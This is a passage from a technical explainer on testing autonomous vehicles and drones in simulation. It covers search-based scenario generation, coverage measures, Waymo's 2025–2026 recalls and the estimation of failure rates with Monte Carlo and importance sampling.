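4. It selects the scenarios with the best scores, mixes their values (crossover) and changes some of them slightly (mutation).
5. It runs the new scenarios, keeps the best of the old and new ones, and repeats the process until the time or the number of simulations runs out.

As an example, suppose a car's software has a fault that makes it take 0.6 seconds to start braking, instead of the 0.1 seconds that the EU rule assumes. The score is the smallest gap during the run, and a lower score is better for the search. The first batch contains four scenarios:

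| Speed difference | Gap at the cut-in | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 25 m | 18.3 m |
| 30 km/h | 18 m | 6.0 m |
| 40 km/h | 24 m | 5.4 m |
| 50 km/h | 28 m | 1.5 m |

All four runs pass. The program selects the bottom two and combines the speed difference of 50 km/h with the gap of 24 m. In the resulting run, the car hits the other vehicle. The time to collision at the cut-in was 1.73 seconds, and the EU rule requires the car to avoid a collision whenever that time is above 1.41 seconds, so the search has found a genuine fault.

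If the search continues with the same score, it will move towards a speed difference of 60 km/h and a gap of 2 m. That leaves 0.12 seconds before impact, so testers learn nothing about the software from the crash. If a search ends without a failure, the software may be safe across these ranges, or the search may have missed a fault.

Fuzzing is a related technique from ordinary software testing, in which a program feeds random or slightly altered inputs to the software and checks whether the software crashes. In driving research the two terms overlap. For example, the fuzzing tool BehAVExplor alters the manoeuvres and paths of other vehicles and uses the tested car's behaviour to guide its search for varied failures.

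### Adaptive stress testing and ACAS X

A search can nearly always produce a failure if it controls the surroundings. An oncoming car can swerve into the lane at the last moment, and no software will prevent the crash. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the most likely path to a failure. Their method needs a model of how probable each disturbance is, such as a gust of wind or another driver's manoeuvre. A reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, chooses the disturbances step by step. Its reward is

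$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without a failure} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

where R_E is a fixed bonus, d is how far the run was from failing, and p(x | s) is the probability of the disturbance x in the situation s. The bonus has to be large enough that finding a failure comes first. After that, the program can only raise its reward by making the path more likely, because adding the logarithms of the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

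Suppose that gusts could push a drone into a box in two ways over ten steps. The first sequence has nine ordinary gusts with a probability of 0.5 each and a violent one with a probability of 0.001. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to −13.1. The second sequence has ten moderately unusual gusts with a probability of 0.3 each, for a total of −12.0. The program selects the second sequence, which is about three times as likely and which a tester looking only for the worst possible gust would miss.

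Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace the existing system, TCAS. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The prototype was a compiled program whose internal state the testers could not see. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that they handled such a complicated simulator by having the search choose only the seeds of its random number generators. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so the search could return to a promising moment by replaying them.

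The testers started with 100 encounters between two aircraft, drawn from a statistical model of US radar data and already likely to end in a near-collision. They varied how the pilots flew, making up to 2,000 attempts per encounter. Pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. They found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100 encounters.

In one near-collision, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots responded. One pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft, and the system changed its instruction too late. Such response delays are normal, so this case was useful to the developers. Another near-collision required one aircraft to turn at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descended fast, which Lee and colleagues judged very unlikely in practice. Some required a pilot to steer against the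 instruction before obeying it. Even the most likely failure from a given starting point can be extremely unlikely.

The 18% is not a failure rate either. In nearly six million simulated encounters from the same radar-based model, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of 0.017%, about a fifth lower than TCAS's. The section on failure rates explains how to estimate how often the failures found by a search would occur.

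### The drone testing competitions

Researchers have compared search methods directly in the drone contest described earlier, in which programs place boxes to bring a PX4 drone within 1.5 m of an obstacle. In 2024, six entrants and an existing tool each had 200 simulations for each of six missions. The score for a test was

$$\text{test score} = \frac{10 \times \text{average points}}{(\text{number of boxes})^2 \times \text{flight time in minutes}}$$

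The test that averaged 0.6 points in the earlier example would score 0.5 with two boxes and a three-minute flight, but only 0.125 with four. The scoring favours simple tests, which developers can understand and rebuild outdoors. The organisers also penalised sets of tests whose flights were almost identical.

WOGAN-UAV won with 53.7 points. It trains a neural network to produce layouts like those that have caused trouble before. TUMB, which came second with 52.0, uses Monte Carlo tree search, the same family of algorithms that Lee and colleagues used for ACAS X. Khatiri and colleagues reported that every entrant found failures in at least three of the missions.

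The number of failures a tool reported was a poor guide to its quality. On one mission, TUMB submitted 69 tests and scored 0.12, while CAMBA submitted 36 and scored 11.84. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (Shrinah, Bennett and Eder, 2026) recalculated the results for the three missions that every edition used, averaging three simulations per test. Only 2 of the 20 TUMB tests checked on that mission brought the drone within 1.5 m on average. Adding up the paper's figures for all six entrants gives 117 of 287 checked tests, or 41%, that came this close. Entrants were supposed to submit only tests that had already failed, so most of the reported failures were not reproduced in the averaged results. The drone's path varies between runs, so a single close pass can happen by chance.

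The organisers changed the rules twice to reward variety:

| Year | Simulations per mission | What determined the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 200 | Test scores, with a penalty for near-identical flights |
| 2025 | 100 | Failures 75%, variety 25% |
| 2026 | 100 | Failures 50%, variety of box layouts 25%, variety of flights 25% |

In 2026, entrants could choose between two software testing events, ICST and SBFT, which ranked them separately. In the recalculated 2026 results, Intelligent-UAV-Gen had the highest hit rate, with 43 of its 56 checked tests confirmed. TLQD had only 21 of 60 confirmed, but its flights varied far more. On one mission, it scored 39.6 for flight variety, against 3.1 for Intelligent-UAV-Gen. A developer might reasonably prefer TLQD's 21 failures, because 43 failures with nearly the same flight path may all come from one fault.

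### Screening tests in a cheaper model

A single flight in the full drone simulator can take several minutes, so a search benefits from first discarding tests that are unlikely to be dangerous. The overall winner of the 2025 competitions, described in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025), did this with a simplified simulator. It kept the drone's real path planner but replaced the flight controller and physics with a few simple assumptions, such as a top speed of 3 m/s, and ran about ten times faster than the full simulator. Only layouts that looked dangerous in the simplified simulator went on to the full one.

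They also chose the layouts using knowledge of the planner. The planner tends to choose paths that point towards the goal, so one box blocks the route at an angle and another stands at right angles to it. Together the boxes force the drone into a tight S-shaped path. In the later recalculation, 24 of this tool's 57 checked tests were confirmed, about the same share as for the 2024 entrants overall. Its advantage on these missions was that its confirmed failures scored well and its flights were reasonably varied.

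With Bennett, they later replaced the simplified simulator with a surrogate, a small neural network that predicts how close the drone will come to a box. They trained it on 2,716 random layouts for a single straight flight. The drone came within 1.5 m of a box in 265 of these, or about 10%. When they used the surrogate to select tests, the drone came that close in 375 of 900 simulations, or 42%. The two rates are not quite comparable, because the 10% comes from the training flight and the 42% from the competition missions.

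On two of the three missions, the surrogate's typical error was about 1.4 m, nearly as large as the 1.5 m threshold. These missions cross the area with the boxes more than once, whereas the training flight crossed it once. Shrinah and colleagues ranked their tool first under the 2024 and 2025 rules and second under the 2026 rules, although they had the advantage of building it after seeing the rules and the missions. Of the four tools in the 2026 comparison, it produced the most varied box layouts but came third or fourth for variety of flights, because the drone often flew much the same way after the boxes were moved.

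*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, November 2026), a system for testing driving software, uses a trained classifier to predict whether a scenario would get the same verdict in a fast simulator and a detailed one. If the classifier is confident that the verdicts would match, the scenario runs in the fast simulator. Otherwise it runs in the detailed one. The search then proceeds as usual.

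They tested two driving systems in three scenarios, with six runs for each method. The fast simulators gave the software the true positions of other road users and simplified the car's physics, which made them 1.8 to 4 times faster. The table gives the average number of failures per run, all confirmed in the detailed simulator:

| Scenario | Fast only | Detailed only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
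| Pedestrian crossing | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Cut-in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Motorway lane change | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

SimFusion also used 31% fewer detailed simulations than testing in the detailed simulator alone. Collecting the training data took 7.4 hours for one of the driving systems. Including this time, spread over six runs, raised the average time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds, still less than the surrogate's 99 seconds.

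Sorokin and colleagues attribute the gain to the classifier, but their own check suggests that much of it comes from mixing the two simulators. SimFusion's advantage over choosing the simulator at random was 17% for one driving system and 22% for the other. In the motorway scenario, that implies about 36 failures per run with random choice, still more than twice as many as with the detailed simulator alone.

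The system also misses failures. When the researchers reran a sample of the tests that had passed in the fast simulator, this time using the detailed one, 20% failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16% in the motorway scenario. Missed failures matter little to a developer who wants a list of bugs to fix, but they make a pass in the fast simulator poor evidence that the software is safe.

### Unrealistic, duplicated and blameless failures

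The main objection to automated search is that it inflates the failure count with crashes that are unrealistic, repetitive or not the tested vehicle's fault. Yan and colleagues describe a search for the highest risk that produced a car swerving out of the blind spot straight into the tested vehicle, leaving no time to react. They consider such an unrealistic result useless to testers.

In a milder but more revealing scenario, another car moved slowly until a small part of it was over the lane line, and then waited. Interfuser, a driving system that plans a path directly from sensor data, failed to steer around the nearly stationary car and hit it. To find such cases, Yan and colleagues trained a model on real traffic data to estimate how natural a scenario is, and added a setting that shifts the search between natural and dangerous scenarios.

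The risk level of the test scenarios can change which driving system scores as safer. Across all risk levels, Baidu's Apollo driving software scored 85.1 for safety and a simple rule-based system scored 61.7. With only natural scenarios, the rule-based system scored slightly higher than Apollo, 86.2 to 84.4. A claim that one system is safer than another therefore means little without the risk level of the tests.

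Duplicates are easier to deal with, because researchers can group similar failures and count the groups. Sorokin and colleagues grouped failures by features such as speed and distance at the closest point. SimFusion found 88% to 100% of the groups in each scenario, while the detailed simulator alone found 60% to 83%, so SimFusion's higher failure count was not just due to duplicates.

A bigger problem is that the tested vehicle may not be at fault in the violations a search finds. In one earlier study, a search produced 1,109 violations in 240 hours, and other vehicles caused all of them. Lu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *DYNNPC*, blame this on fixing the other vehicles' movements before the run begins. A car that follows a fixed path will drive into the back of the tested vehicle if that vehicle stops unexpectedly.

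In DynNPC, the other vehicles decide what to do during the run. They obey traffic lights and signal before changing lanes. By default, they also keep a distance of 30 m from the tested car when they brake or accelerate in its lane or move into that lane. Within these rules they may yield, overtake or drive aggressively. DynNPC uses a search to choose the starting conditions.

Lu and colleagues tested Apollo with DynNPC and four other tools, in 12-hour runs repeated five times. They used manual checks and two diagnostic tools, one based on a language model, to decide who had caused each violation. Violations included collisions, crossing forbidden lines, running red lights and failing to reach the destination.

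| Tool | Straight road: violations per run | Caused by Apollo | Crossroads: violations per run | Caused by Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 246 | 15% | not tested | not tested |
| AutoFuzz | 161 | 17% | 112 | 14% |
| CRISCO | 138 | 49% | 104 | 32% |
| BehAVExplor | 102 | 74% | 85 | 56% |
| DynNPC | 190 | 81% | 85 | 82% |

On the straight road, AV-Fuzzer reported the most violations, but Apollo caused only 37 of them. DynNPC found 153 violations caused by Apollo, and BehAVExplor, the best of the older tools, found 76. The gap was smaller at crossroads, where DynNPC found 70 and BehAVExplor found 47.

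The hundreds of violations that DynNPC found fell into 20 distinct patterns, including every pattern the other tools found (BehAVExplor found 16). In one, two cars had collided and stopped ahead. Apollo perceived them as a single large obstacle in the next lane, lost track of the car blocking its own lane and failed to stop in time. In another, Apollo marked a slowly turning car at a junction as one it could ignore, and drove into its side. Developers can act on 20 patterns far more easily than on hundreds of recordings.

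Apollo was still not at fault in nearly a fifth of the violations DynNPC produced. Lu and colleagues found that an aggressive lane change could satisfy the 30 m distance rule and still leave Apollo too little time to brake. A larger distance reduces these cases but also makes the surrounding traffic less aggressive than real traffic.

Fault may also be the wrong criterion for discarding a test. Real drivers run red lights, and a passenger would want the car to brake for them even when they are to blame. It seems better to discard a test only if a competent driver could not have avoided the crash, which is the standard in the EU's rule for cut-ins. A tester should then keep a test where the red-light runner is visible three seconds ahead, and discard one where the runner appears from behind a lorry a few metres away.

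## Coverage: what it means to have tested enough situations

Coverage is the share of a defined set of situations, requirements or code that the tests have exercised. When a search finds no failures, developers use coverage to judge how much that result shows about the software. High coverage means that the tests have exercised most of the set, but the set may still leave out the situations that matter. Waymo's recalls since 2025 also show that cars can fail in well-known situations.

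### What testers count

| Measure | What testers count | A fault that can survive full coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Instructions, branches or paths that ran | A wrong number in a line that ran |
| Requirement | Requirements with at least one test | Two requirements that conflict |
| Operational design domain | Combinations of road, weather and light | An odd move by another driver |
| Parameter combination | Pairs or triples of values | A failure that needs one more value |
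| Situation | Kinds of encounter with other road users | An encounter missing from the list |

Code coverage comes from ordinary software testing. Suppose a program brakes if the time to collision is below 2 seconds and otherwise holds its speed. One test at 1 second and another at 3 seconds run every instruction and take both branches, so coverage is 100%. If the limit should have been 2.5 seconds, both tests still pass despite the fault. Path coverage is stricter because it counts whole routes through the program, but 20 independent branches make more than a million paths. Code coverage is almost useless for neural networks because the same instructions run whether the camera image shows an empty road or a child, so a single image can cover nearly all of them.

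Requirement coverage measures how much of what the vehicle is supposed to do has been tested. A team with 200 requirements and tests for 190 of them has 95% coverage. But 200 requirements form 19,900 pairs, and a vehicle that meets two requirements separately may fail when they conflict. Most pairs never conflict, but the team has to work out which ones do.

To measure coverage of the operational design domain, testers divide the permitted conditions into cells. Four kinds of road, five kinds of weather and three levels of light make 60 cells, so a team that has tested 45 of them has 75% coverage. If 12 of the 15 untested cells are the heavy-rain cells, the team can merge heavy and light rain into "rain" and have 48 cells, of which it has tested 45. Its coverage then rises to 94% without any new tests. All cells also count equally unless the team weights them by how often their conditions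 occur.

Situation coverage adds the other road users. Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, define a situation as the arrangement at the start of a run, before anything moves. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* also includes how the other road users move during the run. It treats the road layout and traffic pattern as one dimension of coverage and the behaviour of other road users as another, so a team that replays one cut-in on 500 different roads has still covered only one manoeuvre.

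### Ten factors and 1,125 pairs

Suppose a drone team lists ten factors that could affect a delivery: wind speed, wind direction, gust strength, rain, light, GPS quality, payload, battery charge, flying speed and the gap between obstacles. The team picks five values for each. Testing every combination would take 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 flights. At 13 minutes a run, the length used in the earlier cost estimate, a hundred computers would need 2.4 years.

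Pairwise testing settles for less. Every value of each factor has to occur together with every value of every other factor in at least one test. The number of such pairs is

$$\binom{10}{2} \times 5^2 = 45 \times 25 = 1{,}125$$

Each flight has a value for all ten factors, so it covers 45 pairs. The team therefore needs far fewer than 1,125 flights. It needs at least 25, because any two factors have 25 pairs of values and a flight covers only one of them. Flights inevitably repeat some pairs, so a good selection program might need about 45 flights. One computer could run them in ten hours.

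This works well if most faults depend on only one or two factors. If the drone hits an obstacle whenever a strong gust occurs in a narrow gap, some flight in the set should reveal the fault. But a drone might cope with any two of a strong gust, a narrow gap and a heavy payload, and fail only when all three occur together. Ten factors with five values each have 15,000 combinations of three values. Each flight contains 120 of them, so 45 flights cover at most 5,400, or 36%, and at most 7% of the combinations of four values.

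A pairwise set can also miss a fault in a pair it contains. For example, the only flight with a strong gust and a narrow gap might also have a nearly empty battery, so the drone lands before it reaches the gap. The flight passes, and the team counts the pair as tested.

The grid also misses faults that occur between the tested values or depend on a factor it leaves out. If the team tests winds of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 m/s, it won't notice a wobble that occurs only between 7 and 8 m/s. Nor does the grid distinguish a gust that arrives halfway through the gap from one of the same strength that arrives before it. To test that difference, the team would have to realize that timing might matter and add it as an eleventh factor.

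Random selection also covers most of the pairs. On average, 45 random flights would cover 84% of them, and 100 would cover 98%. Deliberate selection is worthwhile mainly when each run takes a lot of time or money, or when missing a pair would have serious consequences.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Tahir and Alexander tested this with SitCov, a program that generates situations at a T-junction in CARLA. Its 12 layouts differ in where the tested car and one other car come from and where they are going. It also varies eight environmental factors, such as road friction, fog density and rain, with six possible values each. SitCov counts how often it has used each layout and each value, and is most likely to pick the least-used ones for the next run. They compared this method with choosing everything at random.

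The tested car was deliberately simple. It used one camera and a ready-made neural network to detect the other car, and it braked when that car filled enough of the image. Tahir and Alexander planted three faults in it, one at a time. The first made the car ignore any detection with a confidence below 95%. The second made it react only to a car in the exact centre of the image, and the third made it wait until the other car was extremely close. The table gives the number of crashes in 100 runs:

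| Selection | No planted fault | Confidence limit too high | Only the centre counts | Reacts too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 | 69 | 54 | 40 |
| Coverage-guided | 30 | 58 | 51 | 37 |

Tahir and Alexander subtracted the 30 crashes that happened anyway, some of which no driver could have avoided. After that subtraction, random selection had triggered the three faults 39, 24 and 10 times, and coverage-guided selection 28, 21 and 7 times. Both methods exposed all three faults. Random selection triggered each one more often, but with only 100 runs per figure, the differences could be due to chance.

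The tie is weaker evidence against coverage than it looks, because both test sets covered practically everything SitCov counts. SitCov balances each factor separately and does not track pairs of factors. With 100 random runs and 12 layouts, the chance of missing at least one layout is about 0.2%.

The planted faults were also easy to trigger. A fault that causes a crash in 7 out of 100 runs will show up in almost any set of 100 runs. A fault that appears only when one particular layout is combined with the densest fog is harder to find. A random run has a 1 in 72 chance of containing that pair, so a set of 100 random runs would miss it about a quarter of the time. A pairwise set would certainly contain it, but SitCov might not, because it balances fog and layouts separately.

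Tahir and Alexander see the main benefit of testing layouts evenly as showing more clearly which ones are difficult for the car. Random selection tested some layouts much more often than others, so the failure rates for individual layouts were erratic and reached 100% in a few cases. Even testing helps with this, but with 100 runs, each layout gets only about eight. If a car crashes in three of eight runs, its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%.

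There is less public evidence on drones. However, Shrinah and colleagues varied the layout of boxes and got similar flights, which shows that tests can cover the inputs well while the drone does much the same thing each time.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* raises the more fundamental objection that counting a box as covered after one run assumes that the run represents all the others in that box. This assumption is safe only if the driving software has what the paper calls determinacy, meaning that if it completes a manoeuvre from some starting point, it also completes it when the test starts from any intermediate point of that manoeuvre.

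For example, suppose a car approaches a junction at 36 km/h from 60 m away, lets another car pass and then turns safely. A second test starts with both cars at the positions and speeds they had two seconds into the first, when the car was 40 m from the junction. Determinate software will turn safely again. Other software might not, for instance because it lacks the earlier camera images from which it worked out that the other car was going straight on. In that case, passing the first test is very little evidence that the software would pass any other.

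The earlier argument about corner cases rests on a second property, rationality: software that passes a hard test also passes easier ones. Most of the eight autopilots tested in the paper did not have both properties. The paper concludes that testing cannot currently give strong enough guarantees, and recommends that developers design autopilots to have both properties.

This is a good argument against treating 95% coverage as 95% of the way to safety. It matters less to a team that uses coverage to look for gaps, because a box with no tests is unexplored however the software behaves. The team can also test each box several times from different starting points, though that multiplies the number of simulation runs.

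The paper also points out that an undemanding test adds as much to coverage as a demanding one, a problem that more boxes won't solve. For example, if a car approaches a green light and can get through without changing speed, it passes the test whether or not it detected the light.

### Coverage is relative to a list

SitCov's layouts and environmental factors combine into more than 20 million situations, but none includes a pedestrian, a cyclist, a crossroads or a traffic cone. A car can therefore reach full coverage without being tested on any of these. Tahir and Alexander chose the T-junction because it is a common place for accidents and because a small set was practical to program. They suggest adding other junctions and road users.

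*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* also limits its scope, covering only what it calls nominal conditions, in which roads have no temporary construction sites and everyone obeys the traffic rules. It says other conditions need special techniques. This restriction makes the analysis manageable but excludes most of what went wrong for Waymo in 2026.

Adding a forgotten factor lowers coverage. Suppose the drone team realises it left out cranes and adds an eleventh factor with five values, from no crane to a crane swinging across the route. There are now 1,375 pairs. The old flights all took place without a crane, so they cover only 1,175 of them, and coverage drops from 100% to 85%, even though the drone and the tests are the same and the team knows more than before. A manager who rewards high coverage would discourage teams from making such discoveries.

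### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's cars have mishandled school buses, floods, roadworks and police officers, even though the company runs billions of simulated miles and its engineers had presumably thought of all four. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and these reports are public. For driverless cars, a recall usually means a software update.

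| Recall filed | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped or slowed for a school bus, then drove on too early | Software update, 5–17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Slowed for a flooded lane on a faster road but did not stop | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
| June 2026 | Drove into freeway construction zones at speed | Software update, 16–29 June 2026 |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | None yet, so no driverless freeway trips |
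| November 2026 | Mishandled a junction where an officer was directing traffic | Software update, finished 6 November 2026 |

An earlier recall, which NHTSA acknowledged in 2025, covered collisions with chains and gates across the road.

**School buses.** US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or holding out its stop arm. Waymo's software also had a feature that kept its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature did not interfere with stopping for school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on. Waymo noticed the first case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph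 and then proceeded. It knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. That same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of such floods. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report, and NHTSA asked for an amended report describing one.

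In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo stopped freeway driving, began installing new software on 16 June and began to return to freeways on 25 June. The update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones better, give those zones a higher priority and slow down if they might be inside one.

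**Closed lanes and police.** The problem came back in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Three of the cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. Another Waymo car tried to get round a police "traffic break", in which police cars weave across all lanes to hold traffic back (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles called driverless Waymo cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from the state's freeways until Waymo can show that they respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The company then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than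 humans*).

The other November recall followed a collision. A Waymo car was obeying an officer who was directing traffic by hand when something briefly hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Both events are ordinary, but a list of test situations could include "officer directs traffic" and "lorry blocks the view" and still have no test in which the second follows the first.

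### Why testing did not prevent them

Several explanations are possible, and they require different fixes. The 2025 report and the two reports from the first half of 2026 do not mention simulation. The school-bus report refers to "successful validation" of the update without giving the method, and the cause field in the flood report is blank. Outsiders can therefore compare the explanations with what the cars did, but they cannot see what the tests contained.

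Perhaps Waymo never simulated the scenario. This is least plausible for floods in general, because Waymo published a flooded cul-de-sac scene generated by its World Model in February 2026, two months before the incident. But it didn't report how its driving software performed there, and traffic in a cul-de-sac is slow, whereas the recall concerns faster roads. If a coverage list had only one entry for floods, the cul-de-sac would be enough to mark it as covered. It is more plausible that Waymo never simulated the traffic break or the hidden officer, although nothing in the public record confirms it.

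The scenario may instead have been in the test set with the wrong rule for passing. The flood and the school bus incidents both fit this explanation well. The car that drove into the flood water would have passed a test that only required it to detect the water and slow down. A test that ended once the car had stopped for the bus would have missed the car setting off again. A better rule for the bus would require the car to stay still until the bus's lights stop flashing and its stop arm folds in. The reports don't give Waymo's pass criteria, so this explanation is only a reasonable guess.

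An inaccurate simulation could also have hidden the fault. This explanation best fits Phoenix, where cars did not recognise real closure signs. Simulated signs might have been cleaner, better lit or more uniform than the ones that road crews put up. The explanation fits the flood less well, since the car did detect the water. To find out, Waymo would have to reconstruct the Phoenix drives in simulation and check whether the simulated cars also missed the signs. It has not published such a comparison.

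The record best supports a failed or incomplete fix. Waymo counted 13 entries into construction zones in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The rate per mile may still have improved, because the totals depend on how much the cars drove on freeways. If, hypothetically, freeway driving had tripled between the two periods, the rate would have fallen by about 70%. Waymo says the autumn incidents arose in unusual circumstances, so the June update may have worked for the cases it addressed but missed similar ones. Even so, a fix for construction zones should work for more than the specific cone layouts that exposed the fault.

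On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into whether the school-bus update worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said all its cars had the new software. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) counts 19 violations recorded by schools in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026), Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays.

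At least one of the later incidents had a cause outside the driving software. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. These are preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A simulation of only the car and the street cannot reproduce such a failure. Testers would need to include the remote worker, with realistic delays and mistakes, and a rule for what the car should do when the worker's answer contradicts its cameras.

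In both the school-bus and construction-zone reports, Waymo says that the software prioritized the wrong aim. In the first, it wrongly put getting out of a bus's way ahead of staying put, and in the second, it put avoiding other hazards ahead of keeping out of the construction zone, according to the company. Each aim is sensible by itself, and the software could have passed a test for each. This is the weakness of requirement coverage described above, and it suggests that testers should keep a separate list of conflicts between requirements.

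### The crash record

Even so, Waymo calculates that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes overall than human drivers, and Sataua reports a 93% reduction in those involving pedestrians. Waymo puts the difference at 55 fewer serious crashes and 357 fewer crashes in which an airbag went off. Based on the percentages, its cars had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, and about 78 airbag crashes instead of 435.

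People also break the rules that Waymo's cars broke. At the Austin bus stop in January, five other vehicles passed the same school bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. When Waymo's safety board decided on the first school-bus recall, it considered how often human drivers pass school buses improperly, but the report doesn't give the rates.

However, most of the incidents behind the recalls involved no collision, so they do not appear in the crash statistics. For example, if a car drives through a construction zone while the workers are elsewhere and hits nothing, the statistics do not record it. Waymo's comparison also uses human crash rates for surface streets, so it is poor evidence about freeways, where the two construction-related recalls arose.

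When one person misreads a row of cones, the driver behind may well read it correctly, but cars running the same software can all make the same mistake. Seven of Waymo's cars, which run the same software, drove into closed lanes on the same day in May. A rare situation missing from the tests can therefore affect many cars at once, wherever it occurs.

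## Estimating failure rates from simulated tests

To estimate the chance of a crash per mile or per flight hour, testers need to know how often each situation occurs in real use, in addition to the test results. A search can only show that a crash is possible, and coverage only shows which situations the tests included.

### What a 2% failure rate means

Suppose a team runs 1,000 hard scenarios and the car fails 20 of them, or 2%. Half the scenarios are very close cut-ins, and half are children running out from behind parked vans. All 20 failures are in the same half, so the car fails 4% of those scenarios.

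If the failures happen during close cut-ins, and a close cut-in happens once in 1,000 miles, the car will fail about once in 25,000 miles. If they involve children running into the road, and that happens once in a million miles, it will fail about once in 25 million miles. The suite's failure rate is 2% in both cases, but the failure rate per mile differs by a factor of 1,000.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, write the calculation as

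$$\theta = \sum_i \theta_i \, Op_i$$

where θ is the probability of failing in a scenario picked at random from real driving, θᵢ is the probability of failing in logical scenario i, and Opᵢ is that scenario's share of real driving. The full set of shares is the operational profile. Multiplying θ by the number of scenarios per mile or flight hour gives the risk per mile or hour.

Teams also need to sample the values within each logical scenario at realistic frequencies. If a team spreads its cut-in gaps evenly from 2 to 30 m, it tests 2 m gaps far more often than drivers encounter them, and its estimate of θᵢ will be too high.

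### Plain Monte Carlo

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to draw scenarios at random with their real frequencies, run them and count the failures. This is the Monte Carlo method. With k failures in n runs, the estimate and its relative error are

$$\hat p = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \text{relative error} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

where p is the true failure probability. The product np is the expected number of failures, so a relative error of 10% (one standard deviation) takes about 100 failures, much as in the earlier mileage calculation. If the vehicle fails once in a million runs, that means 100 million runs.

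In the earlier cost estimate, each run took 13 minutes and cost 43 cents. At that rate, 100 million runs would cost $43 million and take a thousand computers two and a half years. Almost all of that time would be spent simulating uneventful trips.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation, then adjusts the estimated failure rate to correct for this. Suppose a delivery drone crashes only if a violent gust hits it while it has no GPS signal. Violent gusts and GPS loss each occur in one flight in 1,000. If we assume for now that they are independent, they coincide in one flight in a million.

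1. The tester writes down the real probability of each condition, here 0.001 for both.
2. The tester chooses higher probabilities for the simulation, such as a gust in half the runs and GPS loss in a fifth. The two now coincide in one run in ten.
3. The simulator runs flights with these new probabilities.
4. Each run gets a weight, which is its real probability divided by its probability in the simulation. For a run with both conditions, this is (0.001 ÷ 0.5) × (0.001 ÷ 0.2) = 0.00001.
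5. The tester adds up the weights of the runs that crashed and divides by the number of all runs.

In symbols,

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,W(x_i), \qquad W(x) = \frac{P(x)}{q(x)}$$

where I is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, P is the real probability of the run and q its probability in the simulation. About 90 of 900 runs would crash, and 90 × 0.00001 ÷ 900 gives one in a million, the right answer.

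This example assumes the ideal case, in which all crashes have the same weight. If a share f of the n runs fails, the relative error is √((1 − f)/(nf)). With f = 0.1, reaching a relative error of 10% takes 900 runs, which would cost about $390 instead of $43 million.

### How a bad sampling distribution hides risk

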